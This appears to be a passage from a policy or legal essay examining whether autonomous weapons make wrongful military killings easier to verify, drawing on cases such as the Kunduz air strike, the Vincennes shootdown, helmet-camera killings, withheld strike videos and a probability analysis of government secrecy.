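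How much this exception excuses depends on what counts as a malfunction, a term the United States does not define. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians, as its test report predicted, is working normally. The commander in the second situation could hardly call the man's death an accident, because the error rate in the test report and the number of civilians made such errors likely.

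Critics fear that too many deaths caused by autonomous weapons will count as accidents. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns of an "accountability gap" in which no one can prove that commanders or programmers acted with intent or negligence. Its main answer is command responsibility, the rule that commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were likely to commit violations and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. On this view, a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable targeting defects can be guilty of a war crime. The article calls for weapons to keep logs, partly so that courts can decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

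The article acknowledges that command responsibility may not fit a weapon that operates independently, because the doctrine assumes effective control over human subordinates. Investigators can also look beyond the commander. The United States accepts that states are responsible for how their armed forces use these weapons, and that people who commit wrongdoing while developing or testing one could be accountable, at least under domestic law. The Lieber Institute replies that legal immunity is often an obstacle to suing a state, and that the evidence needed may be classified.

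The critics' argument becomes stronger after the first mistake. The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic over Finnmark also ruled that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at headquarters. The judgment, in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's volume, adds that a commander who receives a plainly inadequate report has to ask for more. The judges were dealing with reports of mass killings in occupied territory, so applying the ruling to a faulty classifier would extend it, but the logic carries over well. Once commanders have an audit showing that the classifier confuses pipes with launchers, a second death of the same kind is much harder to excuse.

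An engagement record may therefore do little to help convict anyone of the first wrongful engagement but still be important evidence about the tenth. In a book review that the Asser Institute quotes, ICRC librarian Charlotte Mohr agrees that hindsight should stay out of the courtroom, but thinks "it does have a place in the war room", where learning from mistakes saves lives.

This depends on someone discovering the first mistake. A force that never checks its attacks against what was on the ground will produce no reports of wrongful engagements, and its commanders can keep saying they had no warning. A court could close that loophole by treating the failure to check as a fault in itself.

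### The air strike near Kunduz

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) concerns an attack for which investigators had good recordings but still had to rely on the commander's account. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. That night the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, watched aerial video of the scene while an informant told his staff by telephone that everyone there was an insurgent.

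To get air support, Klein declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. Two American F-15 jets arrived at about 1.10 a.m. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scare people away, but Klein refused. At 1.49 a.m. the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs on his orders. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight.

Investigators had the jets' infrared video and recordings of the radio traffic between the pilots and the base. These helped establish the course of the attack and, unlike most witness testimony, were very hard for anyone involved to influence afterwards. That mattered because Klein had taken part in some of the early inquiries into his own conduct. The court said he should not have, but it saw no realistic risk that the decisive evidence had been contaminated, partly because the recordings "could not be tampered with"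 and the authorities had secured them immediately.

The video did not settle who was on the sandbank. People appeared on it as dots of heat, and even in daylight the Taliban's clothes would not have distinguished them from villagers. When relatives of the dead sued Germany in Bonn, the judges ordered the government to hand over the video and the radio recordings, as DW's *Court to hear Kunduz lawsuit* (2013) reports. *Kunduz trial continues* (Bleiker, 2013) reports that the relatives saw people in the video walking to the tankers with canisters and returning to their villages, while the defence ministry's lawyer called the image "diffuse". Thomas Ruttig, an expert on Afghanistan who testified, said that more than ten Taliban seldom took part in one mission, so such a large group could not have consisted only of fighters.

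The criminal case depended mainly on what Klein had believed, because the German offence required him to have expected excessive civilian harm with certainty. The Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), the German federal prosecutor's decision to close the case, assesses the evidence on Klein's state of mind and on the number of victims. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected to hit only insurgents. The late hour, the distance to the nearest village and the testimony of others in the command centre supported it, and the video was consistent with it.

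The most important support was the informant's assurance, which Klein's staff had checked in at least seven calls. To establish what the informant had said, the prosecutor relied on the captain who passed on the messages. A press article in the papers of the German Bundestag's inquiry into the strike quotes a letter that Klein's superior wrote that evening. According to the letter, the informant had been near the scene but could not see it, and was in telephone contact with the insurgents. The jets' cameras could not have revealed this weakness in Klein's information.

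Hanan argued that an honest belief was not enough, and that Germany should have investigated whether Klein had been negligent in forming it. He also wanted independent experts to examine the images. The European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately, but did not decide whether the strike itself had been lawful. In the separate civil case, the German courts considered more than Klein's own belief and found that he could not objectively have foreseen the presence of civilians. The relatives lost, though Germany had made voluntary payments of $5,000 each to the families of 91 people who died and to 11 of the injured.

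Nobody established how many people died. Reports gave figures from 14 to 142, and local people had removed the bodies within hours. The court said an investigation of a deadly incident on this scale would normally have to establish the number and status of the victims, but accepted that here neither affected Klein's criminal liability.

The evidence also did not settle whether the strike was proportionate. The prosecutor thought that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the value of destroying the fuel and killing the fighters. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the strike could not be considered proportionate and that Klein should not have ordered it. They may have disagreed partly because the inquiry was assessing compliance with NATO's rules of engagement, which the prosecutor considered stricter than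 the law of war.

Some of the best evidence about Klein's decision came from the nearly 40 minutes between the jets' arrival and the bombing. The pilots asked whether they should destroy the tankers or aim at the people around them, a German NATO general said in Focus' *US-Piloten zögerten mit Bombardierung* (2009). They also discussed the size of the bombs with the base, and Klein chose the smaller ones. Investigators could study these exchanges because the attack required several people to talk to one another. If Klein had sent an autonomous drone to the sandbank, it might have recorded sharper images, but there would have been no pilots to question his order and no recording of his replies.

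## What can be recorded of soldiers

Investigators at Kunduz could study Klein's exchanges with the pilots because he had to speak to them by radio. When a soldier on foot shoots someone, investigators may have only what that soldier and his comrades are willing and able to tell them. Defenders of autonomous weapons have good reasons to distrust such testimony.

### Whether soldiers report each other

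In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin quotes, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. If no comrade reports such a killing, investigators may never hear of it.

The survey was mainly about mental health. Army specialists questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October and also held focus groups, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. The American-led command in Iraq had asked for questions on ethics. The specialists wrote these questions themselves and had no established norms for interpreting the answers, according to MHAT V, the report on the following year's survey. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so those who "did not agree" include people who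 chose the middle option. Officials told the Associated Press that they had picked the units most exposed to combat, so the results are a poor guide to the rest of the army.

The figure for soldiers is also in doubt. The Associated Press reported that a little over half would report such a killing, which is consistent with 45 per cent not agreeing. But Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, count only 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent, as willing, which would put the share who did not agree at 56 per cent. Missing answers might explain the gap, since 581 would be 55 per cent of those who answered if about 260 soldiers had skipped the question.

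Either figure is alarming, but the survey measured what soldiers said they would do. The true reporting rate may be lower, because reporting a friend can carry serious risks that ticking a box on an anonymous form does not. Training may raise it. In one brigade, Warner and colleagues found that 36 per cent of soldiers were willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant before a short course built around film clips, and 59 per cent about three months after it. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answer their officers wanted.

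Soldiers' silence about what their comrades did matters most when a killing was deliberate, but most wrongful killings may be mistakes. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A squad that mistook a farmer for a fighter will report, honestly but wrongly, that it killed a fighter.

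### What soldiers see and remember

*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, collects evidence on why soldiers make such mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that the United States lost. These errors came to light because the victims were on the same side as the people who shot them, so the army knew who they really were, which it seldom knows about strangers. Expectation is one cause of such errors, because a gunner who expects to meet the enemy pays more attention to features that fit that expectation. The paper also describes experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A soldier who misperceived a pipe in this way would sincerely testify that he saw a launcher.

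Memory can add further errors. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, studied American service members at a survival school, where instructors interrogate trainees in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. The trainees later tried to identify their interrogators. Nearly seven in ten of those who underwent a high-stress interrogation misidentified their interrogator, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource*, and those who were certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

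Someone investigating a shooting will more often need to know whether the dead man was holding a weapon. Morgan's group came closer to that question in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (2013). They tested more than 800 people at the same kind of camp and gave some of them a questionnaire containing false details. Of the 158 trainees who were not misled, 16 wrongly remembered a telephone in the interrogation room, compared with 365 of the 372 who were misled, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Ah yes I remember it well*. Yale Scientific reports that leading questions also made 27 per cent remember a weapon that the interrogator had not carried.

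After a shooting, a soldier could pick up a false detail from a comrade's remark or from a radio message that the dead man was a known fighter. Investigators can reduce this risk by questioning soldiers early and separately, without leading questions. Morgan thought the trainees who received no misinformation did "a pretty good job", especially on details they could make out from a distance.

The effect of stress on memory is less certain than the effect of misinformation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* combined 27 tests of identification and 36 of recall, and found that high stress made both less accurate. In the survey *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, 35 of 37 eyewitness researchers agreed that very high stress impairs testimony. However, *Correcting myths about stress and memory* argues that the evidence allows no strong conclusion,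 because stress during an event can improve or impair memory depending on the conditions. In the experiment *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, people stressed after an event, just before they received false information about it, accepted less of that information than others did. An investigator therefore shouldn't dismiss a soldier's account just because the soldier was frightened, but has no reliable way to tell which parts of the account are wrong.

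### The tapes of the Vincennes

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 shows how far honest testimony can differ from a recording. In the last minutes before the cruiser Vincennes fired, sailors in its combat information centre reported that the approaching aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might. Several later repeated this to US Navy investigators.

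The ship's Aegis combat system had stored its radar data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, reported that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off, inside its assigned air corridor, while transmitting a civilian identification code. Shortly before the launch, a sailor was calling out that the aircraft was at about 7,800 feet and descending, when it was actually at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

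Fogarty thought that after one sailor reported a military identification signal, the sailors unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment", and Arkin cites the case in favour of robots. As evidence about verification, though, the case supports recording, because people decided to fire and a computer on the same ship kept the data that proved them wrong.

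Investigators could not determine from the tapes how the sailors had come to believe the airliner was descending. One later explanation is that the Aegis system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read out accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner. To test that explanation, investigators would need a record of which numbers each sailor typed and what appeared on each screen. A modern ship could easily store such a record.

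### Cameras on soldiers and drone crews

Drone crews often leave a record of their conversation as well as their video. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times published extracts from the conversation of a Predator crew involved in a February 2010 strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, apparently the strike on three vehicles that Lewis described. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 15 to 23. When analysts watching the video in Florida reported a child, the crew's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour.

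That remark records someone receiving a warning and explaining it away. A classifier's log might show a score falling and rising again, but an auditor would need experiments to find out why. Crews do not say everything they think, though, and they may say less if they expect an inquiry.

Soldiers on foot can also carry recorders. In September 2011 a British marine sergeant, Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban fighter in the chest in Helmand province. A camera on another marine's helmet recorded the shot and Blackman's remark that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. None of the marines reported the killing. Civilian police found the video on a marine's laptop in 2012, during an unrelated investigation. Blackman claimed he had thought the man was already dead, but a court martial convicted him of murder in 2013. In 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter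 because of his mental state.

In May 2012 a helmet camera worn by a dog handler in the Australian special forces recorded a soldier shooting an Afghan man, Dad Mohammad, who was lying on his back in a wheat field. The soldier first asked more than once whether he should shoot. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which broadcast the video in 2020, reported that military investigators had accepted the shooting as self-defence. In 2023 police charged a former soldier with the war crime of murder over the shooting.

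Both recordings supplied evidence that, the 2006 survey suggests, comrades often will not give. They also captured the words spoken before or after the shot, which are better evidence of intent than anything a drone's sensors could record. But chance played a large part. If police had not searched that laptop, or if the dog handler had been looking the other way, the official accounts might still be accepted.

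### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has shown that a force can collect video of attacks systematically and on a large scale. Its drone units upload footage of their hits to a government scheme and earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. By autumn 2025, killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points, twice as many as before, and helping to capture one alive earned 120. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August, and that Ukrainian officials credited them with killing or wounding 18,000 Russian soldiers in September.

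In January 2026 President Zelensky said that video had confirmed 819,737 drone hits in 2025. The scheme therefore receives about 2,250 engagements a day, almost as many as the 2,300 that auditors would have to check on each side of a comparison of error rates. Zelensky also said that video confirmed the deaths of 35,000 Russian soldiers in December, up from 26,000 in October. Human pilots made most of these attacks, some with terminal guidance.

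Before awarding points, analysts in Kyiv check what each drone hit and how much damage it did. The attacking drone's video usually stops at impact, so confirmation often depends on a second drone watching the attack. A second drone would also preserve evidence of an autonomous drone's attack, and Ukrainian units already have a strong incentive to use one.

The scheme is less useful for finding wrongful engagements. An analyst can recognise a burning tank, but when a video shows a man falling in a line of trees, the analyst sees little more than the pilot did. The uploads are also a biased sample. A pilot who realises he has killed a civilian will earn nothing for the video and may get into trouble, so he has good reason not to upload it. An audit would need a random sample of all flights, including those whose videos pilots chose not to upload.

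### Whether being recorded changes behaviour

Trials of police body cameras offer a partial test of Arkin's hope that soldiers would behave better if a robot were watching.

The first well-known trial took place in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013. For a year, researchers randomly assigned each police shift to work with or without cameras. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. If cameras made no difference, chance alone would still split 25 incidents at least this unevenly about one time in nine.

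A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., found no such effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) compared about 2,200 officers, roughly half of them randomly assigned cameras, and detected no difference in use of force or public complaints. This may be because officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which would make the groups more alike, or because the city's police had already gone through years of reform.

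Later reviews disagree mildly. Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration and found that cameras had no consistent effect on officers' use of force, although complaints fell. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2021) estimated that cameras reduced complaints by about 17 per cent and the use of force by nearly 10 per cent.

Officers' control over when a body camera records may affect their use of force more than the camera itself does. Ariel and colleagues (2016) ran trials in several police forces and found no overall reduction in force. Compared with policing without cameras, force was 37 per cent lower where officers followed the rule of recording every encounter from the start and 71 per cent higher where they chose when to record. The trials did not randomly assign officers to obey or ignore the rule, and some officers may have switched on their cameras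 because an encounter was turning violent, so the comparison does not prove that discretion caused the increase.

These results give Arkin's suggestion only weak support, and war differs from policing in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A camera might deter a soldier from executing a prisoner, but it can't stop him from mistaking a pipe for a launcher. It also doesn't deter people who expect approval. Russian drone pilots in Ukraine's Kherson region knew that their drones were filming, but a United Nations commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that their units had repeatedly attacked civilians there and that videos of the attacks had circulated on Telegram.

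Blackman's case shows that soldiers may also respond to observation by avoiding it. A surveillance camera on a balloon covered the area, and the judge who sentenced him found that he had the wounded man moved out of its view before shooting him. The balloon was roughly the kind of unarmed observing machine that Arkin had in mind, but a camera on a comrade's helmet recorded the killing instead.

### Recording without autonomy

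A force could make killing easier to verify by putting cameras on its soldiers, keeping its drone crews' video and conversations, and flying unarmed drones over both groups' operations. None of this requires a weapon that selects its own targets. In a 2022 study that Heller quotes, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin list logs and digital trails among the features that could help an investigation, but concede that the advantages of these features "may not be unique" to autonomous weapons.

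Defenders of autonomy can point out that a camera shows what a soldier faced but not how he interpreted it, whereas a force can store a weapon's internal outputs and rerun its software. But software that only advises a human operator offers most of the same benefit. Autonomy makes the final decision repeatable too, but it moves the human judgement back to the commander who launched the weapon, and that judgement cannot be rerun.

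Under American military law, a service member suspected of an offence can also refuse to answer questions about it, while a weapon has no such right. But a recording is still available if the suspect stays silent, and Blackman's own words on the video were evidence against him. The commander who launched an autonomous weapon may have the same right to silence as a rifleman, and whether the launch was lawful may depend on what the commander knew.

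The argument about comrades is stronger. Heller notes that it may be hard to find out which soldier executed a prisoner if none of his colleagues will incriminate him. He also finds it difficult to imagine someone deliberately using an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime without leaving a trace of the order or the programming. A sergeant can whisper an unlawful order, but a computer needs instructions that it can store. The people who keep the weapon's records may have friends to protect, though.

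Soldiers can also switch their cameras off, cover them or let the batteries run down, sometimes for good reasons, since a camera adds weight and its light or radio signal could reveal a position. Engineers could make a drone unable to fire unless its recorder was working. Few soldiers would accept a rifle with the same restriction, because a flat battery could get them killed. If a drone fails to fire, its operator may miss a target but is usually in no immediate danger. A drone's camera must also point at the target for the drone to aim, while a helmet camera points wherever the soldier's head does.

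This advantage is large, but it belongs to uncrewed weapons in general. A remotely operated drone can have the same lock on its trigger and the same view of its target. The record can also include its crew's voices, and the control station will normally have the video the crew used to decide to fire. If a force replaced riflemen with autonomous drones, its attacks might well become easier to examine. If it replaced remotely operated drones with autonomous ones, auditors could rerun the drone's decision, but they would lose the crew's conversation and, under jamming, perhaps the video as well.

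## Who controls the records and whether states release them

An engagement record helps outsiders only if they can see it. The force that carries out an attack normally chooses the recorder, owns the servers and decides who may watch the video, and it may also have the most to lose from its release. The best-known failures all involve weapons that people aimed and fired. Autonomy might have prevented one or two of them, but the same commanders would control an autonomous weapon's files and keep them on the same kind of server.

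### Attacks that nobody filmed

Between 2014 and 2019 a secret American unit called Talon Anvil chose targets for air strikes against ISIS in Syria. In December 2021 The New York Times, citing interviews with people who had worked with the unit, reported that Talon Anvil had begun to turn drone cameras away from targets shortly before a strike hit, so that there was no video of the result. Drone crews normally keep the camera on the target so that the military can assess the damage. An Air Force officer who had reviewed dozens of strikes told the newspaper that cameras often jerked away at the key moment, as if hit by a gust of wind. He came to believe this was deliberate only after seeing it repeatedly.

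An auditor with only one of those videos would probably have blamed the wind, because seeing the pattern required comparing many strikes. The person who could make that comparison worked for the military.

Engineers could make it harder to avoid recording a strike by programming a drone, autonomous or not, to film its target until a minute after the strike and to log every exception. Anyone who wanted to avoid the recording would then have to change the software, which leaves more of a trace than turning the camera away with a joystick. But the force using the drone would have to choose to adopt such a program.

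A force can also lose records by deleting old files on schedule. At 50 flights a day, the 112 GB of raw video from each 20-minute flight would add up to about 2,000 terabytes a year, so the force would have good reason to delete most of it. The compressed video would take only about 11 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Suppose the force keeps the raw video for 90 days unless someone complains. If a family flees the area and reports a death after six months, auditors will have the compressed video but not the raw video they need for an exact replay.

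### Deleted and missing files

A public inquiry that opened in London in 2023 has been examining whether British special forces unlawfully killed Afghans during raids between 2010 and 2013, and what happened to the evidence. Military police investigating the same raids had asked to examine a server at special forces headquarters and told staff not to alter its contents. Shortly before the police could copy it, special forces personnel permanently deleted an unknown amount of data, according to a 2022 investigation by the BBC's Panorama. The BBC later reported that the inquiry had obtained backup material that might include the deleted files.

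The police can no longer find out what the deleted files contained by reading the original server, and the people who could have protected that server belonged to the organisation under investigation. The files may have been irrelevant, and people delete data for routine reasons, such as moving to a new system.

The Dutch case looks more like poor record-keeping. On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 struck an ISIS bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public learned of their country's role only in October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it. The defence ministry believed that the aircraft's video no longer existed, and an official committee published its findings in January 2025 without having seen it. Later that year, the ministry announced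 that it had found the video.

For about ten years, a force with a modern aircraft, a working camera and an interested parliament could not produce the video of Hawija, its most notorious attack of the campaign. That is a serious failure even if nobody hid the video. An autonomous weapon would produce far more files per attack, including software versions that engineers replace every few months, so there would be more to mislay.

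Copies are the main protection against both kinds of loss. A drone's video often passes through several screens and servers before reaching its users, and each may keep a copy that a person deleting files doesn't know about. But an autonomous drone that works alone may carry the only copy of its record until it lands, and the first person to handle it will belong to the unit that launched the drone.

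### Videos that governments withheld

On 12 July 2007 two American Apache helicopters killed about a dozen people in Baghdad, including the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his assistant, Saeed Chmagh. The crew fired on a group of men after mistaking a long-lens camera for a rocket launcher, although the army's inquiry found that some other men in the group were armed. The helicopters then fired on a van that had stopped to pick up the wounded Chmagh, and injured two children inside.

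The helicopter's gun camera recorded the attack and the crew's conversation. Two weeks later, the military showed part of the video to Reuters editors in Baghdad but did not give them a copy. Reuters tried to obtain one under the Freedom of Information Act and failed. The public saw the video only in April 2010, when WikiLeaks published it. The source was Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who later went to prison for this and other leaks.

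This case is similar to that of the man with the pipe, except that a good recording survived. It showed what the crew could see and what they said about it, but for nearly three years it was of no use to anyone outside the US government.

Sometimes the government that wants to release a video doesn't own it. In March 2003 two American A-10 aircraft attacked a British convoy in Iraq by mistake, killing Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. A British coroner wanted to use the cockpit video, but it was American and classified, and Britain would not release it without American permission. In February 2007 The Sun newspaper published a leaked copy, and the United States then agreed to let the coroner use it. He found that Hull had been unlawfully killed. States that buy autonomous weapons from allies may face the same obstacle, because the seller's government may control the data and the manufacturer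 may control the software needed to read them.

A more recent dispute concerns an American attack on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, the first of many on vessels that the Trump administration accused of carrying drugs. Many legal experts deny that the law of war applies to these attacks. President Trump posted a short video of the strike the same day. In late November, The Washington Post reported that a second strike had killed two survivors of the first as they clung to the wreckage, and the White House confirmed that a second strike had occurred.

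Members of Congress watched the video in private in December. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called it one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the strike, saying he saw two survivors trying to right a boat loaded with drugs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said the Pentagon would not release the full video to the public. Congress passed a law withholding a quarter of his travel budget until the armed services committees received the unedited videos of the strikes.

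Anyone who saw the video could check whether the men were trying to turn the boat over. Himes and Cotton might disagree just as sharply even if everyone had seen it, because part of their disagreement is about law.

In most of these cases, outsiders found out because insiders disclosed what happened. Former colleagues described Talon Anvil's methods, Manning leaked the Baghdad video, and officials told reporters about the second strike on the boat. A conventional air strike may involve pilots, camera operators, analysts and lawyers, any of whom can speak up later. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people who watch each attack, perhaps to none. Defenders of autonomy rightly point out that this removes people who might keep quiet to protect a friend, but it also removes people who might tell a journalist.

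### What forces choose to show

Governments publish military video when it suits them. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied any contact. Within two days the United States released 42 seconds of the drone's video, which showed the fighter dumping fuel as it approached and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller. Releasing video from a surveillance flight risked revealing what the drone's sensor could see, but officials evidently thought rebutting Russia's denial was worth that risk.

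The Trump administration did the same with videos of its strikes on boats, publishing short clips of many strikes, usually ending soon after the explosion, but withholding the full recording of the most disputed one. The published clips make it harder to argue that releasing any footage from those cameras would endanger American forces, but the full recording may reveal other secrets, such as how long the aircraft could watch unnoticed.

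A state can withhold facts without releasing anything false. The Pentagon published an edited version of Fogarty's report only six and a half weeks after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and it included radar data that contradicted the crew's testimony. But the published version did not disclose that the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who was America's most senior military officer at the time, acknowledged this in 1992.

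Critics of the military also edit the recordings they release. WikiLeaks published a long version of the Baghdad recording and a shorter one with captions that drew attention to the cameras but not to the weapons that some of the men seemed to be carrying. In this case, viewers could check the short version against the long one.

An autonomous weapon's record contains more kinds of information, which gives a force more ways to release it selectively. A force could publish the last ten frames before an attack, with a steady label and a confidence score of 0.94, and leave out the previous minute, when the label kept changing. It could publish the score without the threshold, or both without the report warning that the classifier confused pipes with launchers, and few journalists would know to ask for what was missing.

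Armed forces have very rarely, if ever, voluntarily published the complete record of a wrongful attack. One of the fuller disclosures came after an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, killing 42 people. The military published an investigation report of more than 3,000 pages the following April, but blacked out many passages and left out the gunship's video. The Pentagon released the Kabul footage after a lawsuit.

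Uber did not control what the public learned about its software after the crash in Tempe, because the NTSB had the legal power to demand evidence and published its report along with much of the supporting material. Few armed forces answer to an outside body with comparable powers to investigate their attacks.

### Good reasons for secrecy

A recording can reveal how well a sensor works. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a failed rocket launch in Iran. Amateur satellite trackers used the shadows and the apparent shape of the round launch pad to work out the direction it was taken from. They matched this to the orbit of an American spy satellite, USA 224, and estimated that the picture could show details about 10 centimetres across. An enemy who knows how much detail a drone's camera can show can work out how far away the drone must be before it can no longer make out a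 launcher.

Recordings also reveal tactics. A lengthy video shows how long a drone circles before attacking, from what height and direction it attacks, and what makes its operators lose interest. Enemy soldiers who know this can hide at the right moments or stage an innocent-looking scene. The information usually loses value as forces change their methods and equipment. In 2022 the US government declassified the original of the picture Trump had tweeted.

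The outputs of an autonomous weapon are more sensitive than ordinary video. Suppose a force publishes records showing that a man with a bare launcher scored 0.95 and a man with a launcher wrapped in sacking scored 0.55. Any enemy who reads them will learn that sacking lowers the score. With thousands of images and their scores, enemy engineers could train a classifier to give similar answers, then test disguises on it until they found one that worked. They could also look for an object that makes civilians score highly and leave it where an attack on civilians would embarrass the force.

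A leak about a classifier affects every weapon that runs it, so a force has the best reasons to keep scores, thresholds and software secret. Those are what set a machine's record apart from ordinary video, which is a problem for the claim that killings by machines are easier to verify.

Forces also have reasons to withhold records that are unrelated to the enemy. Publishing evidence before a trial can influence witnesses and jurors. The law of war protects prisoners from public curiosity, and relatives of the dead may not want footage of the deaths made public. Safety investigators sometimes promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will admit mistakes. That last reason applies poorly to a machine's records, because a classifier will produce the same scores whoever reads them, though engineers might become less candid if their emails were public.

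Most of these reasons justify withholding part of a record, or withholding it for a time. A force could reduce the resolution of a video, remove the coordinates and release it after a trial is over. It is harder to justify hiding the date of an attack, the existence of a recording, or the number of people the force believes it killed.

### Laws that protect the secrets

Government officials can withhold records without proving to the public that their reason is good. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to officials' predictions about harm to national security. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record, which lawyers call a Glomar response. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the CIA could not use this response to conceal whether it had any interest in drone strikes, because officials had already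 discussed the strikes in public. The ruling did not require the agency to release the records.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that was supplied by the special forces, the units at the centre of the Afghanistan inquiry, or that relates to them. The exemption applies even when there is a public interest in knowing about an attack. In some civil cases, British judges can also examine secret evidence in closed hearings that exclude the people opposing the government, and a security-cleared lawyer represents their interests.

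In lawsuits, the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber testing secret equipment had crashed in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board wanted the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. The Court accepted the claim without reading the report.

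The daughter of one of the dead men found the report online in 2000, after the Air Force had declassified it. It contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force might have meant that details of the bomber itself were sensitive, which was not absurd in the early Cold War. Even on that generous reading, the privilege had kept evidence of negligence from the families for half a century.

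Relatives have a somewhat better chance of obtaining records where the European Convention on Human Rights applies. The European Court of Human Rights requires investigations into deaths to involve the next of kin as far as necessary to protect their legitimate interests, which can lead to the disclosure of records. But the convention covers only some military operations abroad, and neither the United States nor Israel is a party to it.

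### How little silence reveals

If governments withheld only embarrassing records, outsiders could treat every refusal as a confession. The good reasons for secrecy make this impossible.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrongful. It withholds the records of all 100 and, for ordinary security reasons, those of 720 (80 per cent) of the other 900. Of the 820 withheld records, 100 concern wrongful strikes, so the chance that any one of them does is about 12 per cent. Before the force refused to release it, the chance was 10 per cent, so the public learns almost nothing from the refusal.

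How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the force withholds harmless records. The general formula, if *q* is the share of harmless records that it withholds, is:

chance that a withheld record is of a wrongful strike = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

| Harmless records withheld | Chance that a withheld record is of a wrongful strike |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
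| None | 100% |

A force that normally publishes its records puts itself under pressure to publish the ones that make it look bad. If it kept nearly everything secret, it could hide its mistakes with almost no damage to its reputation. A commander who understood this would have a reason, besides security, to classify harmless videos.

The published records are actively misleading. All 180 of them show lawful strikes. Someone who took them for a random sample could apply the rule of three and announce, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1.7 per cent of the force's strikes were wrongful. The true figure is 10 per cent. If outsiders had instead drawn 180 strikes by lot and the force had released those records, about 18 would have been of wrongful strikes. The public would see the same number of videos and the force would give up the same number of secrets, more or less. Only the method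 of choosing would differ. (Outsiders would still need ground truth to recognise the 18.)

Withholding evidence sometimes reveals what it would show. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but don't have to. The seller with the best goods has a reason to show proof. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers have worse goods on average, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to show proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by showing proof, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst goods.

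The same reasoning relies on two assumptions that usually fail in war, so it doesn't show that armed forces would publish their records without a law forcing them to. The first is that disclosing proof does the seller no harm, but a strike video may reveal how good a sensor is. The second is that buyers know the seller has proof. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if some sellers really have no evidence, those with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

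Autonomous weapons could make Dye's problem better or worse. Suppose a force's drones normally come home and accidents destroy only 5 per cent of their records. Of 1,000 records, accidents will destroy 50, including about 5 of the 100 on wrongful strikes. If the force secretly destroys another 20 records of wrongful strikes, about 25 of the 70 missing records, or 36 per cent, will concern wrongful strikes. Outsiders would then have good reason to be suspicious of any missing record.

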